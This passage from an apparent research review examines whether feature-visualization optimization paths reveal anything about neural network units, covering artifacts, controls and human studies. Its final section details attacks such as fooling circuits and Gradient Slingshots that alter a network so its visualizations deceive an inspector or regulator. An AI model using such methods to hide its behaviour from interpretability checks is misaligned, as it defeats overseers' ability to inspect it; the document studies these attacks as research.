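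For images, *Feature Visualization* compares the steepest directions for one target under three measures of distance and finds them radically different. The sign-based direction has more fine detail than the ordinary gradient, and the direction in decorrelated coordinates has less. If broad shapes appear before fine texture in a run, the choice of coordinates is one possible reason.

The choice of parameterization can also affect the endpoint. Each maximum has a basin of attraction, the region from which the optimizer reaches it. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* notes that a new parameterization changes the sizes of these basins and therefore which result is likely. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their own coordinates only sped up the search or also led it to different maxima.

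### How large the effect is in language models

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) provide unusually direct measurements in *Progressive Cramming*. They searched for a single vector that makes a frozen language model reproduce a passage word for word. The vector goes before the passage in the model's input, in place of a token embedding. They started with only the first token of the passage. Each time the model reproduced all the tokens so far, they added the next one and continued the search from the current vector. The path consists of the vectors at the end of each stage.

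They repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, with four learning rates (step sizes). The last column gives the number of perpendicular directions needed to account for 99 per cent of the variation along the path.

| Learning rate | Tokens reproduced | Path length | Directions for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,298 | 738 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 1,064 | 4,861 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 934 | 15,424 | 138 |
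| 1.0 | 1,286 | 29,061 | 187 |

Runs with the smallest and largest learning rates reproduced nearly the same number of tokens, but one path was 39 times as long as the other. Across four models, vectors that started from the same point and perfectly reproduced the same text typically ended about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from each other as from their starting point.

Changing the parameterization made the path far more complicated by one measure and simpler by another. When Tarasov and colleagues confined the vector to combinations of 256 learned directions, the average path on Llama grew from 6,174 to 243,424 in length, but the number of directions needed for 99 per cent fell from 83 to 59. The schedule also mattered. On SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model, adding 128 tokens per stage instead of one cut the length from 1,051 to 83 and the number of directions from 33 to 2.4, though the model reproduced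 about 335 tokens either way.

One summary, the number of steps needed to absorb each new token, did track a property of the model. It rose with the token's surprisal, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives the token after the preceding text. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models. However, surprisal takes one forward pass to compute, while the searches took up to 10,000 steps per passage, so the path was an inefficient way to learn which tokens are hard for the model to predict. The analysis also used only one learning rate per model, so it is unclear whether the correlation is equally strong at others.

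### The choice of target

Raising a classifier's logit differs from raising the probability in another way, besides the influence of the other logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit. The softmax probabilities do not change, because a common factor cancels:

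$$\frac{e^{z_k + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{z_k}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

The gradient of logit $k$, however, changes from $\nabla z_k$ to $\nabla z_k + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

Suppose one model has two logits, $x_1$ and $-x_1$, and a second model has $x_1 + 3x_2$ and $-x_1 + 3x_2$. The two models give identical probabilities for every input. Gradient ascent on the first logit moves in the direction $(1,0)$ in the first model and $(1,3)$ in the second. The second path moves mostly along $x_2$, which doesn't affect either model's probabilities. Raising the probability, lowering the cross-entropy loss, or raising the difference between the two logits would give the same path in both models.

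The appropriate target depends on the question. The dependence on $x_2$ is real and helps explain what raises this particular logit, but it is irrelevant to why the model prefers one class to the other. Feature visualization often uses logits because, as *Feature Visualization* reports, the pictures look better.

Srinivas and Fleuret propose a reason why logits give recognizable pictures even though their gradients could be almost anything. They treat the logits as an implicit model of how likely an image is, given its class, so gradient ascent moves towards images that are likely under that model. They trained four versions of one classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, and ran gradient ascent on the logits of each. A separately trained classifier recognized 59 per cent of the images from the standard version, which had a test accuracy of 78 per cent. A version trained to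 make the implicit model worse still had an accuracy of 75 per cent, but only 16 per cent of its images were recognized. A version with a penalty on large gradients reached 77 per cent accuracy and 80 per cent recognition. Classifiers with similar accuracy can thus differ greatly in how recognizable their gradient ascent images are.

Using the loss as the target solves the problem only for models with exactly the same predictions, because nearly equal losses can have very different slopes. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to a loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

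Even a modest change to the loss can alter the path. Tarasov and colleagues divided the logits in their loss by a constant, which doesn't affect which token ranks first. On Pythia-1.4B, raising the constant from 0.1 to 0.5 shortened the path from 9,792 to 7,595 and increased the number of reproduced tokens from 582 to 600.

### Random walks that look organized

Researchers often picture a path in thousands of dimensions by projecting it onto two or three. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Lorch applied it to the weights of small image classifiers during training. In every successful run, position along the first component rose steadily, while position along the second rose until about halfway and then fell. Some later components traced circles or Lissajous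 curves, the looping figures that two oscillations at right angles produce. Lorch suggested that oscillation might be a general feature of gradient-based training.

Two years later, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a random walk produces the same patterns. In their walk, each step is an independent random draw, with no preferred direction. They proved that when the walk is long and the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps, component $k$ accounts for a share

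$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variance. This is about 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second. The position along component $k$ at step $t$ of $n$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t / n)$. For $k = 1$, this moves steadily from one extreme to the other. For $k = 2$, it turns around at the halfway point. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

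A random walk with many more dimensions than steps also produces smooth curves in a PCA plot, so a smooth arc is no evidence that an optimizer followed an organized route. This is relevant to a feature visualization run of 2,560 steps in 150,528 pixel coordinates. Momentum doesn't change the predicted share of variance in each component in the long run. A constant drift does, because the first component captures it, while the other components still look like a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found roughly this combination when they examined the training of ResNet-50, a large image classifier. Only the excess movement along the first component needed an explanation, since a plain random walk would also have produced the curves.

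Smoothness and small shifts between observations can also produce such waves, which *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) calls phantom oscillations. For this reason, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) interprets turning points in its own PCA plots cautiously. It treats one trend as meaningful only because the loss on unfamiliar inputs, measured separately, shows the same trend.

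### A warning from studies of training loss

Training is a parallel case in which the optimizer changes weights instead of inputs. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) plotted the loss along a straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones. The loss usually fell smoothly, and the paper concluded that the tasks were "relatively easy to optimize".

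Later work weakened both the observation and the inference. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (Frankle, 2020) found that in larger modern networks the loss stays high until close to the end of the line. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas et al., 2021) identified training choices that reliably prevent the smooth fall, and also found the fall on lines between a starting point and a solution from a different run. *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) varied the data, the starting weights and the optimizer, and compared the shape of the curve with the accuracy of the trained network. Starting from a network already trained on other images removed any rise in loss along the line and improved accuracy. Most of the constant learning rates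 tested also removed the rise, but they reduced accuracy. The shape of the curve was therefore not a reliable indicator of the trained network's accuracy.

### Controls

Each of these problems suggests a check that a researcher can run before attributing a pattern in a path to the model.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Several starting points | The pattern is an accident of one start |
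| Several optimizers and step sizes | Momentum, the sign rule or overshooting produced it |
| A second parameterization | It exists only in one set of coordinates |
| An untrained network with the same architecture | It would appear without anything the network learned |
| Random directions with steps of equal length | Any sequence of steps of that size would show it |
| A summary chosen before seeing the results | It is the most striking of many plots |

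Repeated starts also show how much the path varies for a single unit. If two runs on the same unit differ as much as runs on two different units, the path cannot distinguish the units. Changing the optimizer or the parameterization will nearly always change the numbers, so the test is whether the conclusion still holds. For example, a finding that unit A takes more steps than unit B is more convincing if the order stays the same with plain gradients and with only their signs, in pixels and in Fourier coefficients. Prompt optimization needs an equivalent check, because the path also depends on the kinds of edits that the language model rewriting the prompts tends to make.

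Paths from a trained network should be compared with paths from an untrained one, because some of their properties, such as low-loss connections between inputs, can be present before training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this kind of comparison in interpretability more widely. Its title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a language model with random weights. A finding about a trained network should therefore beat the same analysis on a random network, as well as chance. However, randomizing all the weights changes many things at once, including the size of the gradients. The paper also suggests milder versions, such as randomizing one block of layers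 or using a partly trained network.

The random-direction control keeps the length of every recorded step, replaces its direction with a random one, and adds the steps up into a new path. Tarasov and colleagues did this and counted the directions needed to account for 99 per cent of the variation. On SmolLM2-1.7B the real paths needed 33 and the random ones 41, so a random walk would also show most of the apparent simplicity. On Llama-3.1-8B the real paths needed 83 and the random ones 51, so the real paths spread over more directions than chance would predict. Running the network on the random path as well shows whether the target responds to any movement of that size.

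A related check keeps the real steps but shuffles their order. On Llama, long steps tended to follow long steps. The correlation between the lengths of neighbouring steps was 0.44, and it fell to zero after shuffling. On the smallest model, it was zero even before shuffling. This check doesn't replace the other controls, because its result can vary with the learning rate. On SmolLM2-1.7B, the share of passages with significant bunching of this kind was 60, 92 and 78 per cent at three learning rates.

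Choosing the summary in advance matters because a path can be summarized in many ways. Lorch projected each run onto all 66 pairs and 220 triples of the top 12 components, and picked the published examples by hand to highlight visual features. That is reasonable for exploration but not for a test. With 20 independent summaries and a 5 per cent threshold for each, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one looks significant when there is no real effect. A researcher can explore on some units, settle on one summary, and then test it on units that were not used to choose it.

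## Do feature visualization paths tell us more about a unit than the final image?

Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's extremes reveal little about its other responses. They also tested whether the shape of a path is related to how well people understand the unit. They reasoned that units that compute simpler functions should be easier to understand, and they measured simplicity by how straight the path was.

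### Straighter paths and easier units

The test covered 84 units of Inception-V1, the image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Each unit already had an interpretability score from Zimmermann and colleagues, based on how well people could use its visualizations to tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones. For each unit, Geirhos and colleagues took the 20 ImageNet photographs that activated it most, started feature visualization from each one and ran it for 512 steps, and recorded the gradients and the iterates.

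Their first measure is the angle between successive gradients $g_j$ and $g_{j+1}$:

$$a_j = \arccos \frac{g_j \cdot g_{j+1}}{\|g_j\| \, \|g_{j+1}\|}$$

The second is the distance from iterate $x_j$ to the straight line between the start $x_0$ and the endpoint $x_N$, as a fraction of that line's length:

$$d_j = \frac{\min_{0 \le s \le 1} \|x_j - (x_0 + s(x_N - x_0))\|}{\|x_N - x_0\|}$$

They averaged both measures over the 20 starts and then over the steps. The two measures can disagree. Under plain gradient ascent in pixels, a staircase of 512 equal steps turns by 90 degrees at each step but is never farther from the straight line between its ends than 1/512 of that line's length. A semicircle of 512 steps turns by a third of a degree at each step but gets as far from the line as half the line's length.

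Over the first two steps, the angle had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the interpretability score (p = 0.001), so people did better on units whose gradients turned less at the start. The correlation weakened when the average included more steps. The distance from the line had no significant correlation with the score, whether averaged over the whole path (0.02, p = 0.86) or over shorter stretches.

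A correlation of −0.36 is modest and accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in ranks. With 84 units, its 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly −0.53 to −0.16. The interval for the whole-path distance is about −0.20 to 0.23, so that distance is unlikely to have an equally strong correlation.

Geirhos and colleagues computed the correlation for all 511 path lengths and then highlighted the early steps, where it was strongest. Neighbouring lengths share most of their data, so these are far from 511 independent tests. A p-value of 0.001 would survive a correction for about 50 independent tests. Picking the strongest result is therefore unlikely to explain the whole correlation, but the true value is probably weaker than −0.36. Geirhos and colleagues call the finding "very preliminary evidence" and say they do not fully understand why the two measures gave different answers.

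The early angle also requires very little of the path. For plain gradient ascent with a small step size $\eta$,

$$g_2 \approx g_1 + \eta H g_1$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the activation at the starting photograph. The first angle therefore measures how quickly the gradient changes close to that photograph. Two or three gradients at each of 20 photographs are enough to estimate it, or 40 to 60 per unit, while the full runs took 10,240. In this test, the part of the path that predicted human performance came before the optimizer had produced anything like a finished visualization.

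The correlation could have other explanations. Units in early layers may have both straighter paths and easier visualizations, and Geirhos and colleagues do not report the correlation within single layers. If the runs kept the software's standard random shifts and rotations, those also added to the angles. Curvature also depends on the coordinates, so the ranking of the units might change under another parameterization.

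Nobody seems to have published a replication yet. A good one would fix the number of steps in advance, compare units within the same layer, and try a second network. It could also test whether people understand a unit better after seeing its path, which this experiment did not do. The correlation only concerns which units people understand from the final images.

### How the network processes synthetic images

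Most feature visualization runs start from noise instead of a photograph. This makes their paths harder to interpret, because a network can respond strongly to a synthetic image without processing it the way it processes photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues examined this in Inception-V1, using units in the last layer because each corresponds to a known class. They picked 10 classes at random, made 10 visualizations for each, and compared the activations from these images in every layer with those from correctly classified photographs of the same class. They measured similarity by rank correlation, scaled so that 1 means a visualization and a photograph are as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they are only as similar as photographs of different classes.

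The similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, for example, a visualization of a cat would produce activations about as different from a cat photograph's as a picture of a pizza would. Similarity rose in the last third, which is partly to be expected because the optimizer was increasing a number in the last layer. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

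Differences in the earliest layers might not matter much, because those layers respond to edges and textures that can vary between pictures of the same thing. Differences in the middle layers are a bigger problem, because researchers often describe units there as detectors of object parts, and a good visualization of a cat should contain a cat's parts.

A reviewer suggested that the network might process the visualizations differently from photographs simply because they are unlike its training data. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from NINCO, a dataset that contains none of the ImageNet classes. Two photographs of the same NINCO class were still more alike inside the network than a visualization and a photograph of its class, except in the last few layers. An ordinary difference from the training data therefore doesn't explain the result, although the visualizations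 may be further from that data than NINCO is.

This comparison used only final images, but Geirhos and colleagues also studied intermediate steps in the same work. To prepare for deliberately altering a network, they ran 35,000 optimizations from noise, 35 for each of 1,000 class units. They kept 15 images from each run, spaced so that the early steps were well represented, and trained a small classifier to distinguish these images from photographs. The classifier was right 99.5 per cent of the time on units it had not seen in training. Since the test images came from all stages of the runs, images along nearly the whole path must be easy to distinguish from natural images.

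Suppose an ear appears in the picture at step 300 and the unit's activation jumps. This is evidence about how the unit responds to that ear in that synthetic picture. To find out whether ears have the same effect in photographs, one has to add or remove them there. The path is still useful because it suggests which change to try.

One could also repeat the layer-by-layer comparison at every iterate, to see whether any stretch of a path activates the middle layers as photographs do. Such a stretch would be a better guide to the unit's ordinary behaviour than the endpoint. But similar activations would still not be enough to trust the picture. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass. A visualization that shows a realistic cow on grass may pass the comparison and still mislead people about what the unit detects.

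### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that begins with a photograph $x_0$ and tries to keep the network's processing natural as the activation rises. At each step, the optimizer increases

$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda \, \| f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \|$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations of an early layer. The first term rewards activation of the chosen unit. The second penalizes images that the early layer represents differently from the original, and the researcher sets the strength of this penalty, $\lambda$.

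The method passes a version of the layer-by-layer comparison. Averaged over layers, accentuated images of a class correlate more closely with photographs of that class than the photographs do with each other. This result requires the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the network processes the image less and less like a natural one, and the image ends up resembling an ordinary feature visualization even though it started as a photograph. If $\lambda$ is too large, the early layers match well but the later ones less so.

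This drift may be one reason why only the early angles mattered in the test on 84 units. Those runs also started from photographs, apparently without such a penalty, so their first iterates were close to natural images and their later ones probably were not. The participants' scores depended on how units respond to natural images.

*Feature Accentuation* also warns that the amount of change along a path can be misleading. An image that already shows the feature as strongly as possible is at a local maximum, so the optimizer does not change it, whereas an unrelated image can change a great deal. When the optimizer started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the school bus logit, bus-like details appeared, although the iguana inhibited that logit more than almost any other. A long path can therefore mean that the feature was absent at the start. The paper proposes fading out changes in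 regions that did not contribute to the unit's response to the original photograph. This requires a separate attribution map, scaled using a large set of photographs.

In one experiment, participants saw an image that strongly activated a unit for a reason that was not obvious, then chose which of two similar images also strongly activated it. Their mean accuracy was 50.3 per cent with no explanation, 55.9 per cent with the photographs that most activate the unit, and 58.4 per cent with accentuated images, which are the endpoints of optimization paths. The reported p-value for the improvement is 0.021, but each mean has a standard error of about 5 points, twice the gap between the last two. Of 53 items, accentuation gave the best result on 22, no explanation on 17, and the photographs on 14. This is weak evidence that the endpoint of a path helps more than photographs do, and the experiment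 did not test the intermediate images.

### Adding up the gradients

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) introduced MACO, a method that does use the intermediate steps. It is mainly meant to produce clearer images from large modern networks, where the older Fourier method tends to fill the image with fine, noisy detail. Each wave in an image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases $\varphi$, usually for 256 steps.

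By the chain rule, the gradient for the phases is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial \varphi} = \frac{\partial a}{\partial x} \, \frac{\partial x}{\partial \varphi}$$

The first factor on the right is the gradient with respect to the pixels, which the optimization already computes at every step. Fel and colleagues store these gradients and average them over the run to map where the activation was most sensitive to the image. They use this map to set the transparency of the final image, so that areas with little influence fade.

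Fel and colleagues then tested whether the map helps people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and guessed which copy activated a class unit more. Each participant did this for 19 classes in three networks. One group saw MACO pictures with the map applied, another saw MACO pictures without it, a third saw pictures from the older method, and a control group saw none. The researchers excluded 17 people who did significantly worse than chance, which left 174.

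| Visualizations shown | Odds of a correct answer, relative to no visualizations |
|---|---|
| MACO with the map | 2.0 |
| MACO without the map | 2.5 |

For someone who would otherwise guess right half the time, these figures correspond to about 67 and 72 per cent correct. Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group that saw the older pictures, which did not differ significantly from the control group. The MACO group without the map scored higher than the one with it, but not significantly. So MACO's pictures helped people, but adding the map, which used the record of the path, brought no measurable benefit. The map might still help people judge where something is, since participants in this study judged only which image activated the unit more.

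Averaging also discards the order of the steps, so a shuffled path would give the same map. The method treats the iterates as an unordered collection of images at which to measure gradients. SmoothGrad, an earlier attribution method that inspired this one, similarly averages gradients over noisy copies of one image. Comparing MACO's map with the average gradient over 256 noisy copies of the final image would show whether the iterates are a better choice.

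For some purposes, a map made from real photographs may be enough. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied directions in a network's activation space that were supposed to represent concepts such as "car" or "building". Finished visualizations showed that the car direction also responded to roads and vegetation. To map where each direction responds in a photograph, they multiplied its weights by the photograph's activations at each position, without optimizing an image. These maps showed that the building direction often relied on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps as a sign that the scene was outdoors. This fault was hard to see in the other visualizations.

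The human studies of MACO, feature accentuation and *VITAL* (2025), a more recent feature visualization method, all used finished images, so none of them tested whether people learn more by watching an image change. In the *VITAL* study, 58 participants rated how well a generated image matched a word or a set of photographs, and described images in their own words. A fair test would show one group several frames from a single run and another group the same number of finished images from different runs. Photographs would be a useful third condition, because Borowski and colleagues, and later Zimmermann and colleagues, found that people predict a unit's behaviour better from strongly activating photographs than from feature visualizations.

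### One gradient stretched into a sequence

Mahdisoltani, Mahdisoltani and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Steerable Lens*, produce sequences that are meant for viewing. An image of one class gradually turns into another, such as a handwritten 3 into an 8. They first split the image into small striped patterns of several sizes and orientations, each with a strength $A$ and a phase $\Phi$ that determines its exact position. They then compute a single gradient toward the target class and convert it into a shift $\Delta\Phi$ for each pattern. Frame $k$ of the sequence has

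$$\Phi_k = \Phi_0 + k \, \Delta\Phi, \qquad A_k = A_0$$

The network's gradient at the first image sets the direction, and every later frame follows by arithmetic. In effect this is a fixed path in phase, and however many frames it has, it adds nothing to what we know about the network beyond that one gradient unless someone runs the network on the later frames. Running it matters because a gradient can be a poor guide away from the point where it was computed. For the earlier example $3x - 2x^2$, the slope at 0 is 3, so extrapolation predicts a value of 3 at $x = 1$. The function peaks at $x = 0.75$ and has fallen back to 1 at $x = 1$.

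The evidence for the method consists mainly of example sequences. In one, a 3 becomes an 8 as its two openings close, and in another, the mouth on a sad face begins to turn upwards. In the simplest example, a network learned to classify whether a white disk was above, below, left or right of the centre. The sequences move the disk in the right direction but also smear it, and Mahdisoltani and colleagues conclude that the network responds to the disk's centre of mass and not its outline. That may be correct, but shifting the phases while holding the strengths constant could by itself smear a disk. When they used ordinary Fourier waves instead of local patterns, the changes spread across more of the image, so how a sequence looks depends partly on the coordinates used to represent the image.

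One could easily test the claim about the disk directly by giving the network round and smeared shapes with the same centre and comparing its outputs. For the handwritten digits, one could close the openings of a 3 by hand and measure how much the score for 8 rises. Mahdisoltani and colleagues list the assumption of a constant direction as a limitation and call for numerical measures of how faithful the sequences are to the network.

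### Finding a class in a black image

An optimizer can reach its target without finding anything in the image it started from. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) demonstrates this with an image that contains nothing to find.

Kim and colleagues scored attribution maps by restoring pixels in order of the credit each map gave them. An optimizer built for this kind of test instead chooses the pixels directly to get the highest score. For each pixel, it sets a blend between the photograph and a plain background, and it takes 100 steps at each of five levels of coverage.

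They then replaced the photograph with an all-black image. The background colour was roughly the average of the training photographs, so the optimizer could draw patterns by varying the blend of black and background from pixel to pixel. For ImageNet networks, they ran the optimizer once for each of the 999 classes that the network did not already predict for the black image. They counted a run as successful if the requested class became the network's top prediction.

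| Network | No constraint | Two-sided filter | One-sided filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.8% | 0.1% | 93.8% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| ResNet50 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.9% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 100% | 0.1% | 20.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 99.5% | 0.1% | not tested |

The first five are convolutional networks, and DeiT-Small is a vision transformer. Without a constraint, the optimizer could make all six predict nearly any class. The black image contained no evidence for one class over another, so the pattern that led to each prediction came from the optimization.

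The filters in the other columns restrict the path at every step. The two-sided filter cancels any part of the gradient that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image, while the one-sided filter does this in only one direction. In the black-image test, the two-sided filter keeps the network's activations close to their values on the black image, so the near-zero success rate is expected if the filter works. The one-sided filter fails completely on AlexNet and VGG16 but works on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, so a constraint that works on one network may have no effect on another.

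Zhang and McMillan's optimizer edits a mask rather than synthesizing an image freely, but the same problem applies to feature visualization. An activation curve that climbs from a photograph to a high peak is weak evidence that the optimizer found something in the photograph if it also produces a similar curve from a black image. Running the optimizer from a blank image, and towards classes unrelated to the photograph, gives a baseline for how much of the curve any starting image would produce.

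Zhang and McMillan also checked how the optimized inputs achieved their scores on real photographs. To find the channels that supported the network's original prediction, they switched off channels in a late layer one by one until the prediction's probability had halved. They then repeated the pixel-restoring test with those channels off. The unconstrained optimizer kept 79 per cent of its score on VGG16 and 82 per cent on ResNet50, while the ordinary attribution methods kept between 34 and 46 per cent. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 made almost no difference to any method. The unconstrained optimizer therefore reached the same class largely through channels that the original prediction did not depend on.

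This test and the black-image test can give conflicting results. On VGG16, the one-sided filter reduced the surviving share of the score to 42 per cent, within the range of the ordinary methods, but the same filter let the optimizer find 95 per cent of the requested classes in a black image.

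## Can a model be altered so that its paths mislead?

Someone who controls a network's weights can change what feature visualization displays. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a startup that wants to hide part of a model's behaviour from a regulator who inspects it with feature visualization, though they don't know whether this will ever be realistic. They built their attacks mainly to show that a unit's visualization can be unrelated to what the unit does on photographs. The same attacks affect paths, because the optimizer computes every iterate from the altered network.

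### A unit with a hidden switch

Suppose unit $F$ of Inception-V1 responds to feathers and unit $D$ responds to doughnuts. The attacker wants a unit $A$ that detects feathers in photographs but produces a doughnut under feature visualization. Geirhos and colleagues do this with what they call a fooling circuit. A small classifier $E$ outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and three more units combine the signals:

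$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is at least as large as any activation of $D$ or $F$. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$. For a synthetic image, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. For example, with $k = 100$, a photograph with $D = 1$ and $F = 9$ has $A = 9$, and an iterate with $D = 8$ and $F = 3$ has $A = 8$.

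The circuit works only if $E$ recognizes iterates at every stage of a run. The researchers therefore used the classifier from the previous section, which they had trained on images from all stages of the optimization. It has only six small convolutional layers, yet it correctly classified 99.66 per cent of held-out photographs and 99.31 per cent of held-out synthetic images. Switching off the random shifts and rotations in the visualization method changed the pictures substantially but did not change the classifier's accuracy. Without retraining, the classifier also reached 99.19 per cent on a ResNet-50 that had been trained to resist adversarial attacks.

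The researchers could permute the visualizations of the whole last layer by giving each of its units such a circuit. Visualizing one unit then produced another unit's picture. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent.

If $E$ is 0 on and around the iterates, $A$ has the same activations and gradients as $D$ there. An optimizer with the same starting point and random draws then follows the same path on both. No measure of the path can distinguish the false doughnut detector from a real one, though testing both on a single photograph of a feather could. This is a working example of the earlier point that a path constrains a function only near the inputs it visits.

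Geirhos and colleagues also prove that such a network exists for any optimizer and any distribution of starting points, provided that the iterates never coincide with natural images. So although repeating a run with several optimizers can rule out an accident of one optimizer, it doesn't protect against an attacker who has anticipated all of them.

In practice, the classifier's errors could reveal the circuit. If the classifier mislabelled an iterate, $A$ would briefly respond to feathers and the activation curve would jump. An error rate of 0.69 per cent would mean three or four jumps in a 512-step run if the errors were spread evenly, although they may well cluster in a few runs. The final picture would probably show no trace of these jumps.

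The attacker can also display a picture that no existing unit detects, such as the Mona Lisa. To do this, the researchers replaced $D$ with a unit whose single filter is as large as the input and contains the painting. Wherever this unit is active, its activation is linear in the pixels, so its gradient is always the painting and plain gradient ascent in pixels follows a straight line. The early angle between gradients predicted how well people understood 84 ordinary units, and by that measure this unit should be among the easiest to understand. The researchers chose the best-looking steps for their published examples, which were steps 6, 32 and 6 for the three hard-coded pictures and step 512 for all three ordinary visualizations.

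### A branch that switches on late

Extra units of this kind are easy to find for anyone who reads the network's code. A second method from Geirhos and colleagues still changes the architecture, but it needs no classifier. It adds a term to a unit's output $y$:

$$\bar{y} = y + \max(0,\, \bar{w} \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer. The filter $\bar{w}$ combines the unit's original filter with a strong pattern orthogonal to it, and $b$ is negative enough to keep the added term at zero for natural images. Feature visualization usually drives activations far beyond their natural range, where the added term becomes nonzero and dominates. In one layer of ResNet-50, the method made the visualizations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

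The attack also worked when the visualization started from a photograph. The added term is zero for a photograph, so the run must first follow the original unit's gradient and turn towards the false picture only after the term becomes active. A record of the run would therefore show the unit's ordinary behaviour followed by a change in the gradient, whereas the endpoint shows only the false picture. Geirhos and colleagues suggest a similar countermeasure, raising the activation only to a chosen threshold instead of maximizing it. They expect that an attacker who knew about this could adapt, and that new attacks and defences would then keep defeating each other.

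### A corridor to a false peak

Gradient Slingshots, an attack by Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, leaves the architecture alone and changes only the weights. The attacker picks a false target image $s$ and fine-tunes the network so that gradient ascent from the usual starting noise leads to $s$. In its latest version, the attack reshapes the unit's activation in three connected regions:

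- a small region around the expected starting point, called the slingshot zone;
- a small region around $s$, called the landing zone;
- the corridor between them, called the tunnel.

In these regions, the activation should follow a quadratic function with its peak at $s$:

$$g(x) = \gamma\left(s^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top x\right) + c$$

Completing the square shows that this is a constant minus $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|s - x\|^2$, so the activation depends only on the distance to $s$. The gradient is $\gamma(s - x)$, which points straight at $s$ from everywhere. One step of plain gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ gives

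$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\gamma(s - x_t)$$

and subtracting both sides from $s$ gives

$$s - x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\gamma)(s - x_t)$$

The distance to the false target therefore shrinks by the same factor at every step. If $\eta\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, every iterate lies on the line segment between the start and $s$, so the path never leaves the corridor. If $\eta\gamma$ is between 1 and 2, the iterates land on alternate sides of $s$ but still converge to it.

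Bareeva and colleagues illustrate the attack with a network that classifies points in a plane. All the data lie within 5 units of the origin, the expected start is $(15, -20)$ and the false target is $(20, -10)$. The corridor is far from any data, so the network can behave strangely there without misclassifying any of it. With $\eta\gamma = 0.1$, the distance to the target falls from 11.2 units at the start to 10.1, 9.1 and 8.2 over the first three steps.

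Fine-tuning balances two losses. The manipulation loss measures how far the unit's gradient is from $\gamma(s - x)$ at random points in the corridor. The preservation loss measures how much the activations of this unit and others in its layer have changed on ordinary images. For two large transformers, the researchers matched the activation to $g$ instead of the gradients, which was much faster but worked less well in convolutional networks. They also chose $\gamma$ so that the gradient at the start is about as large as it was before the attack, which makes the attack hard to detect from the size of the first gradient.

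### A Dalmatian and a penguin

On ResNet-50, the attack focused on the output unit for wolf spiders and used a photograph of a Dalmatian as the false target. The first column below is the weight on the preservation loss, and the remaining weight is on manipulation. The last column is similarity as measured by CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, averaged over 100 runs.

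| Weight on preservation | ImageNet accuracy | Similarity of the visualization to the Dalmatian |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered network | 76.13% | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 76.00% | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 75.77% | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.13% | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.52% | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 21.97% | 0.60 |

At a setting of 0.64, the visualizations resemble the Dalmatian and the network makes about one more error per hundred images. At 0.70 the attack has hardly any effect, so the attacker has to search for a good setting. The unit still detects wolf spiders. Its AUROC, the probability that it responds more strongly to a random wolf spider image than to a random image of something else, was 1.00 before and after the attack. The attack also worked on all ten of the other output units that Bareeva and colleagues tried. Attacking the wolf spider unit left the visualizations of other units nearly unchanged, so they would not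 have alerted an inspector.

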